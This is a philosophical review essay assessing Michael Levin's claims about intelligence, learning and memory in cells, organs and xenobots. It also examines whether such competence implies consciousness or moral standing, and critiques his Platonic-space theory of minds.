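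Biologists need evidence about ancestry to claim that amoebae and flatworms inherited the same ability, but not to compare how well the two reach their goals. An engineer can likewise compare how much lift the wings of a bat, a beetle and an aeroplane produce, even though bats and beetles evolved their wings separately.

In a footnote, Figdor distinguishes researchers such as Levin, who apply cybernetics to living things, from those who start with evolutionary biology, and aims the argument at the second group. Figdor (2023), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, treats the cybernetic approach as a valid research programme in its own right. Researchers who use it deliberately ignore what systems are made of and how they are related, which is why the approach can cover machines as well as organisms.

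The cybernetic approach doesn't cover Fields and Levin's claim about descent, which is that evolution reused strategies from one problem space in another. To support this claim, they would have to show that the later strategies developed from the earlier ones. Evolution might instead have arrived at feedback and trial and error many times because they are useful.

### Can a single cell learn an association?

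Associative learning means linking two events, as Pavlov's dogs linked the bell with food. *Where Association Ends* (Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence for it in invertebrates, plants and protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, Loy and colleagues argue that the evidence from the bacterium *E. coli*, the pond organism *Paramecium aurelia* and the slime mould *Physarum* is limited, and that researchers have been unable to replicate at least some of it. Figdor, citing the same review, calls the results in plants inconclusive.

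Other changes in behaviour are easy to mistake for an association. An organism that has received several electric shocks, for example, may react more strongly to everything, which biologists call sensitisation. To rule this out, experimenters need comparison groups, such as one that receives the shocks without the signal.

The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* describes a comparison of this kind in brittle stars, relatives of starfish that have nerves but no brain. Julia Notar fed some of them in darkness and others in the light. After two weeks, those fed in darkness started crawling around soon after the lights dimmed. Those fed in the light mostly stayed hidden, so darkness alone was not enough to bring them out.

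Early experiments on single cells often had weaker controls. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* explains what went wrong in several of them, and *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* discusses the last one in the table.

| Organism | Apparent learning | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *Stentor* | Contracted in response to light after receiving light and shocks together | The shocks alone may have made it more reactive |
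| *Paramecium* | Gathered at a bare wire that had earlier carried bacteria | Bacteria remained in the water near the wire |
| *Stentor* and *Paramecium* | Escaped from the bottom of a narrow upright tube | They swam upwards less |
| *Paramecium* | Avoided a vibration after receiving vibrations and shocks together | The shocks may have caused sensitisation |

The psychologist Beatrice Gelber ran the wire experiments. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) revisit her research in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* and argue that the criticisms of it are open to reinterpretation. They see her absence from the historical record as a sign of how firmly biologists believed that single cells could not learn. Their paper does not replicate the experiments, but it gives good reason to repeat them with better controls.

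More recent experiments are more promising. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019), researchers exposed *Amoeba proteus* to an electric field and a chemical that attracts it at the same time. The amoebae then moved in a pattern consistent with an association between the two, which lasted 44 minutes on average. A related species behaved similarly. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (2021) extends the comparison across species and mentions a result in the slime mould *Physarum*. It normally moves towards warmth, up to about 30°C, but preferred cooler places after training with food and a temperature gradient. The case for associative learning would be strong if independent laboratories obtained the same results and if cells that received the two stimuli at unrelated times did not change in the same way.

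It can also be unclear what has done the learning. *E. coli* changes its gene activity in almost the same way when the temperature rises as when oxygen runs low, probably because the two changes occur together in a mammal's gut. The bacterium responds to one change as if it predicted the other. But this link probably evolved over many generations, in which case no individual bacterium had to learn it.

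The evidence is better for habituation, a simpler form of learning. Habituation means responding less to something after repeated exposure, as people do when they stop noticing a ticking clock. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes an experiment in which *Physarum* had to cross a bridge containing quinine, which it normally avoids, to reach food. Over five days it became less reluctant to cross. It still avoided caffeine, and moulds that had become used to caffeine still avoided quinine, so tiredness or a general loss of sensitivity can't explain the change. The change persisted after the mould fused with another mould of the same clone.

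Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that these experiments are difficult and welcome the criticism. They also argue that no sharp line separates habituation from cognition, because the same nerve circuits can support both simple associations and logical operations. This may be true, but it doesn't show whether an amoeba has formed an association. The navigation definition doesn't require associative learning, so finding that amoebas can't form associations would not refute it. But that finding would weaken the claim that people can train single cells much as they train animals, which is an important part of Levin's case for treating cells as more than regulators.

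### How much of the dispute is about words?

One way to find out is to describe the evidence without the disputed words and see what the two sides still disagree about. Critics can accept that a brief change in voltage has lasting effects on how a flatworm regrows, so whether to call these effects a memory is mainly a question about language. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about plants. When an insect wounds a thale cress plant, the chemical glutamate sets off waves of calcium that trigger defences in distant parts of the plant. Botanists agree that this happens but disagree about whether to call it cognition or sophisticated physiology.

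The ban would change only vocabulary, so it would not settle other disagreements, such as whether an amoeba can link two stimuli, whether a flatworm's voltage pattern specifies the shape of its head, or whether plants and animals inherited the same ability from a common ancestor.

Pamela Lyon, a leading advocate of basal cognition, defines cognition as the mechanisms an organism has for "becoming familiar with, valuing, and interacting productively with" its environment, as quoted by Chis-Ciure and Levin. The organism uses these mechanisms to meet its needs, the most basic of which are survival, growth and reproduction. An amoeba that follows a chemical to food meets this definition. An insulin pump does not, because it has no such needs, but it has a little intelligence under the navigation definition. Adams would say that neither one thinks. Lyon, Levin and Adams could agree about everything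 the amoeba and the pump do and still classify them differently.

We can also call cells intelligent without calling them cognitive. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat cognition as a vaguer concept that includes intelligence, and they admit that high search efficiency does not by itself amount to cognition in Adams's sense. If intelligence is only a measure of performance, we can say a flatworm has some intelligence without deciding whether it thinks, just as we can call a boat fast without knowing whether it has an engine.

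This position avoids most of Adams's objection. But in ordinary speech "intelligent" implies thought, so many readers will take the claim to be stronger than it is. Chis-Ciure and Levin themselves go beyond the modest version when they end by asking what cognition could be if it is not what they have measured. A critic can fairly answer that it must be something more, since a sinking bead can also get a high score.

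Supporters of basal cognition also disagree about when to use mental or computational terms. Rorot (2022), in *Counting with Cilia*, argues that cognition exists at all scales of life but warns against describing everything as information processing. A passive walker is a legged machine that walks down a gentle slope without a motor. One could say it processes information about the slope's steepness, but ordinary mechanics explains its movement better.

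Rorot reserves the language of computation for mechanisms that have the function of processing information, such as the part of a cricket's hearing system that filters sound. This restriction is useful because it turns part of the dispute into a question for biologists. They would need to find out whether the electrical connections between a flatworm's cells have the function of carrying information about the body's layout, or affect that layout only as a side effect of doing something else.

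Chis-Ciure and Levin compare the dispute to earlier deadlocks in cognitive science, citing a 2025 article by Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims among other works. They think the dispute persists partly because researchers in different fields disagree about the smallest unit that can have cognition, and they hope a numerical measure will help. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, also sees a stalemate between rival frameworks, but suggests that thinking of plants as cognitive may matter more as a guide to research than as a way of classifying them.

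### Does the vocabulary lead to discoveries?

Chis-Ciure and Levin make a similar proposal for cells. They argue that scientists should extend a term such as "memory" to a new kind of system if doing so improves prediction and control, and leads to more discoveries than conventional terms do. To pass this test, the term must have contributed to the discoveries, not merely been used by the people who made them.

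An experiment with pea plants passes this test better than most. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe how Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) divided each plant's roots between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply. Theories of how animals and people make decisions suggest when a gamble is worthwhile. Suppose a plant needs 5 units of nutrients to survive. A constant pot that provides 8 units is safer than a variable pot that provides either 4 or 12. But if the constant pot provides 3 units and the variable pot either 0 or 6, only the variable pot offers a chance of survival.

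The peas behaved as the theory suggests. They grew more roots in the constant pot when it met their needs, and more in the variable pot when the constant one did not. A botanist who thought only about how roots absorb nutrients would have had little reason to try this experiment. However, the result doesn't show that the plants weighed the risks. Natural selection could have favoured plants that followed a simple growth rule and behaved the same way, and Segundo-Ortin and Calvo acknowledge that simple rules may explain some of the flexible behaviour they describe.

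Levin's best example is the normal-looking flatworms. If a worm's body stores a rewritable memory of its target anatomy, researchers have reason to look for a changed memory in worms that look unchanged. But Levin's group at first assumed that the drug had not affected these worms, so the idea of memory did not lead them to predict the result. The idea has been more useful since, because it encourages researchers to look for ways to reset the pattern.

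Critics can point to an equally impressive discovery made without the vocabulary of intelligence. Suppressing the gene *β-catenin-1* makes a worm grow a head at any wound, whereas octanol, the drug in Levin's experiments, produced two heads only some of the time. Molecular biology therefore gives better control over where heads form, although this result does not explain why worms that look normal can still carry the effects of an earlier treatment.

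The choice of words can also discourage research. Biologists who assumed that single cells could not learn had little reason to repeat Gelber's experiments. Figdor similarly warns that researchers can block progress if they dismiss a species from the outset. She notes that praying mantises could help improve the definition of stereopsis only because researchers accepted early on that the insects had it. This is a strong argument for testing cells for memory and learning, but not for assuming they have either.

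A vocabulary can lead to discoveries and still be wrong. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on the efficiency of steam engines while thinking of heat as a fluid called caloric, which does not exist. Adams could therefore accept every discovery Levin's vocabulary has led to and still regard it as a metaphor.

Levin's answer depends on Dennett's view that having a goal is just behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by ascribing that goal. On this view, if researchers can keep predicting the results of new experiments from a description of a cell's goals, the description is true in the only sense it could be. If Adams is right, successful predictions don't settle whether the cell has states that are about anything, and researchers would have to examine the mechanism to find out.

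## Does intelligence in this sense imply consciousness or moral standing?

A system can be intelligent in this sense without being conscious or having moral standing. Saying that a liver navigates a problem space well means only that it reliably reaches a goal. Saying that it is conscious means that it has experiences, such as pain, and saying that it has moral standing means that its interests matter for their own sake, not just because a person needs a liver.

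Chis-Ciure and Levin look for the "mark of the cognitive" in how efficiently living systems search. Neither their formula for search efficiency nor the five parts of their problem space refers to what a system feels. An insulin pump has a little intelligence by this standard, but hardly anyone thinks it has feelings.

People can also navigate without experiencing what guides them. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man, known as TN, who was blind by ordinary tests because strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He still walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything, apparently unaware of the obstacles. Avoiding an obstacle therefore doesn't prove that someone consciously saw it. But TN was conscious in other ways, so his case doesn't show that a whole animal could manage without experience.

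### Complex minds and conscious ones

In *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, Schleisman and Levin (2026) argue that the evidence linking consciousness to complex cognition is "tenuous". They take their examples from humans because almost everyone agrees that humans are conscious. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, yet later wrote eloquently about a rich inner life. A woman known as EG was born without a left temporal lobe, which is usually important for language, yet she finished graduate school and learned Russian well enough to dream in it.

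Keller and EG both had complex minds, though, so their cases don't show that consciousness and complex thought can occur separately. They show that both can survive without the usual senses or arrangement of the brain. Children with hydranencephaly, who lack most of the cerebral cortex, are a better example, which Schleisman and Levin mention only in passing. Some of these children smile and cry in response to events around them, and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms thinks they have feelings. If Solms is right, experience needs much less cognition than a typical adult has.

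Schleisman and Levin also warn against judging consciousness by behaviour. People with locked-in syndrome are almost completely paralysed but usually have intact minds, and doctors can find the condition very hard to diagnose. Aliens who watched warehouse workers following a scanner's instructions under time pressure might conclude that the workers had little inner life. These examples show that a narrow range of behaviour is weak evidence against consciousness, but not that skilful behaviour is good evidence for it.

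Schleisman and Levin consider an alternative theory that consciousness depends on the brainstem, which tracks the state of the body. They know of nobody who has lived to adulthood without one. But the brainstem also controls breathing, so people would die without it whatever its role in consciousness. If the theory is correct, a liver could affect how a person feels without having any feelings of its own.

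### Could a liver be conscious?

Levin thinks we should take seriously the possibility that organs are conscious. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he argues that our reasons for attributing consciousness to other people also apply to organs. He points out that you don't feel other people's consciousness any more than you feel your liver's. Nor does he regard the liver's lack of language as evidence that it has no mind. In the IAI interview *Michael Levin*, he calls the belief that only brains have capacities such as memory and learning "just an assumption".

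Levin is right that not feeling any consciousness in our liver doesn't prove it has none, but the rest of the analogy is weaker. We usually infer that other people are conscious from what they do and say, and from how closely their bodies resemble ours. The liver does resemble the brain somewhat, since it grows from the same egg cell and has some of the same kinds of ion channel. But we know something about which organs matter to our own experience. A general anaesthetic can remove experience while the liver goes on regulating blood sugar, and people who receive a new liver don't acquire the donor's point of view.

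The liver's competence is therefore not what makes a person conscious. The liver might still have experiences the person doesn't know about. But each of us can directly observe only our own consciousness, which seems to depend on a brain, so it gives us little reason to expect a liver to be conscious.

### Care and moral duty

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, by Doctor, Witkowski, Levin and colleagues (2022), connects intelligence to ethics more directly. It defines stress as the gap between a system's current state and its best state, care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and pursue that relief.

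Doctor and colleagues compare agents by the largest goals they can pursue, measured in space and time. They call this range a care light cone, after the region of space and time that light from an event can reach. A bacterium's concern extends to nearby sugar over a short period. A dog's extends further, but probably not to events 100 miles away in two months. Humans can care about what happens after their deaths. An agent can also care about things it cannot affect, so the range of its care may differ from the range of states it can physically reach.

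An agent's range of care grows when it begins to treat other beings' stress as its own problem. Doctor and colleagues suggest that this needs no new kind of mechanism, because sensors that once monitored the agent's own state could monitor someone else's. They connect this growth to the Bodhisattva vow, in which a Buddhist commits to seeking awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. They also propose that the scope of a being's care should guide our moral duties towards it, and that neither what it is made of nor how it originated can settle those duties.

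Moral standing probably doesn't depend on what a being is made of or how it came to exist. If a friend turned out to have been grown in a laboratory, it would still be wrong to hurt them. But the scope of a being's care is a doubtful replacement for those criteria. A thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 17°C has a gap of 3 degrees to close, which is stress by this definition. If its heater breaks, we have no reason to help unless somebody is cold. The word "stress" ordinarily suggests distress, but the definition doesn't establish that there is any.

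Newborn babies are a problem for the opposite reason. Their concerns hardly extend beyond milk, warmth and the people nearby, but few people think hurting a newborn matters less than hurting an adult with plans for the next century. The scope of a being's care may be a better guide to its responsibilities than to its moral standing, because we can blame someone for ignoring another person's distress only if they are able to care about it.

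### Sentience as the ground of moral standing

The main rival view is that only sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, gives a being moral standing. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was not whether they could reason or talk, but "Can they suffer?" Peter Singer made a similar argument central to animal ethics in the 1970s. If a thing has no experiences, damage to it can be bad for its owner or users, but not for the thing itself. This explains why a newborn has moral standing and a thermostat doesn't.

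Some environmental philosophers disagree, holding that every living thing has a good of its own. A tree, for example, is worse off without water even if it feels nothing. Their view resembles the claim that a starving cell has a stake in finding food, and it would give moral standing to the cell but not to the insulin pump. But their view doesn't follow from the navigation definition, which doesn't distinguish living things from machines.

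Levin thinks the right question about consciousness is "what kind and how much". A further difficulty with this gradual view is that if moral weight also came in degrees and rose with competence, every organ and cell would have some. If each of the roughly 30 trillion cells in a human body had a trillionth of a person's moral weight, and the weights could be added, the cells would together count for as much as 30 people.

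A defender could say that a cell's moral weight is far smaller than this, that such weights can't be added together, or that weights below some threshold don't count. These replies are all reasonable, but each needs an ethical argument, because we can't choose between them by measuring how well cells navigate.

Living liver donation shows how the views differ in practice. A surgeon may remove more than half of a healthy person's liver to save a patient, and the rest then regrows. The donor's pain and the patient's life clearly matter, but the views differ on whether the loss also matters for the liver's own sake.

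| View | Does the loss matter for the liver's own sake? |
|---|---|
| Navigation definition | It gives no answer |
| Scope of care | Perhaps a little, because the liver works to restore its size |
| Every living thing has a good of its own | Only if an organ counts as a living thing and not just as part of one |
| Sentience | Only if the liver feels something |

Researchers need evidence other than a search efficiency score to find out whether a system feels anything. In a 2021 review for the British government, Jonathan Birch and colleagues looked for evidence that crabs, octopuses and their relatives have pain receptors connected to brain regions that combine information, that painkillers change their responses, that they tend their wounds, and that they seek out painkillers when injured.

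Levin could fairly object that some of these criteria assume a nervous system, but researchers could adapt others to xenobots, which are swimming balls of frog cells. They could injure some xenobots and test whether these stay longer than uninjured ones in water containing an anaesthetic. A difference would be weak evidence of feeling, since the injury or the drug might slow them down. Xenobots also respond to sound, according to the IAI interview, but this does not show that they feel, since microphones respond to sound too.

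### Minds as patterns outside the physical world

Levin has since proposed a much more ambitious link between competence and consciousness. In *Ingressing Minds* (*Philosophies*, September 2026), he argues that minds are patterns in a structured, non-physical space that "ingress" into the physical world through bodies. He calls this Platonic space, after Plato's theory that perfect forms exist independently of physical things. In his view, a body gives a mind access to the world but doesn't create the mind, and consciousness is "the view from the Platonic space into the physical world".

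In *A short argument on Platonic Space*, Levin (2026) starts from mathematics. He argues that some mathematical facts are not physical, because no change to the laws of physics would alter them. Mathematicians discover these facts and can't choose them. The facts also matter in the physical world, and evolution can exploit them without creating them. Levin then conjectures that the same space contains active patterns as well as fixed ones, and that some of the active ones are minds. He hopes to replace talk of "emergence", which he thinks often just labels a surprise, with a map that helps researchers find the next surprise.

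One of his examples is Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.669. In a simple model of a population that limits its own growth,

next year's population = *r* × this year's population × (1 − this year's population)

where the population is a fraction of the largest possible and *r* is the growth rate. When *r* passes 3, the population stops settling at one value and alternates between two. It begins to cycle through four values at about 3.449, eight at 3.544 and sixteen at 3.564. Each interval between these points is between four and five times as long as the next, and the ratio approaches 4.669. Physicists have measured similar ratios in heated fluids and electrical circuits.

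The blog post *Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026) explains such universal patterns more modestly, arguing that different physical systems can share the same constraints and that mathematics describes the results without causing them. Feigenbaum's constant fits this explanation well because it appears in a broad class of systems whose feedback follows a curve with a single smooth hump. Levin can correctly answer that physics alone doesn't explain why such a curve leads to 4.669, but a mathematical explanation need not be a cause.

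Levin gives two definitions of a cause. The first is whatever best explains why one thing happened and not another, and a mathematical fact might qualify. The second is something that, if changed, would have changed the effect. The second definition is a problem for Levin's argument because he also holds that nothing in the physical world can change mathematical facts. An experimenter can change the fluid or the circuit, but not Feigenbaum's constant.

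The step from numbers to minds is even larger. Closer To Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* points out that philosophers have traditionally regarded abstract objects as unable to cause anything, and asks whether Levin's continuum blurs the difference between real experience and impressive goal-directed behaviour. Even a sympathetic reader may not accept that the patterns are active. Footnotes2Plato's *Dialogue with Michael Levin* compares Levin's view with that of the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that the forms themselves don't change, although their relevance to the world does.

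The wider reception has been mixed. *Intelligent Design advocates buy into Platonic nonsense* (2025), a post on the evolution blog Panda's Thumb, criticises people who use Platonist biology to argue that natural selection is insufficient. It argues that a plant can flower at the right season without any outside form to guide it, because selection has favoured plants that flower then. This argument works for plants but only partly for xenobots, because their overall form has no history of selection.

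Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 474*, is enthusiastic about Levin's research agenda but finds no "home-run experiments" to support the theory. Natalie Wolchover's Quanta Magazine essay *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) opens with Levin's remark that none of his unpopular positions has drawn more pushback than this one.

### Does the definition need this view?

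The navigation definition does not require a non-physical space. A biologist can describe a problem space without deciding whether it exists anywhere. Fields and Levin published the definition in 2022, and Levin began discussing his Platonic view publicly only in 2025. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, Levin accepts that goal-directed development doesn't by itself motivate the Platonic view and that a simpler view is possible.

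*Ingressing Minds* connects the two ideas. In a passage Clark quotes, it describes some patterns as "goal states toward which systems try to navigate in various problem spaces". This would explain where a xenobot's goals come from, if it has any. But the goals in Platonic space would themselves be unexplained, unless researchers could learn something about that space by other means.

Levin plans to measure the effort that goes into making a system and compare it with the form and behaviour that come out. Any surplus would be a "free lunch" from Platonic space. Counting everything that went in is difficult. Frog skin cells already have beating cilia, so a researcher who didn't count this inheritance would mistake a xenobot's swimming for a surplus. The sorting lists that Levin also cites have no such hidden history, but their apparent detours came from how the researchers measured progress.

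A complete physical explanation of a xenobot wouldn't refute Levin either. In *Platonic space*, Levin (2025) holds that non-physical patterns could guide events even in a world that followed Newton's laws exactly. If a computer simulation built only from physical laws reproduced everything the xenobot did, he could regard the simulation as another body for the same pattern.

A fairer test would compare predictions about a new kind of living construct before anyone makes it. Levin's group could use its map of patterns to predict the construct's shape and behaviour, while a rival group used cell mechanics and gene activity. If Levin's map repeatedly did better, biologists would have good reason to use it. They would still need a separate argument that the patterns lie outside the physical world, because a map that predicts well can have a physical explanation. Mendeleev's periodic table correctly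 predicted undiscovered elements decades before physicists explained its pattern by the structure of atoms.
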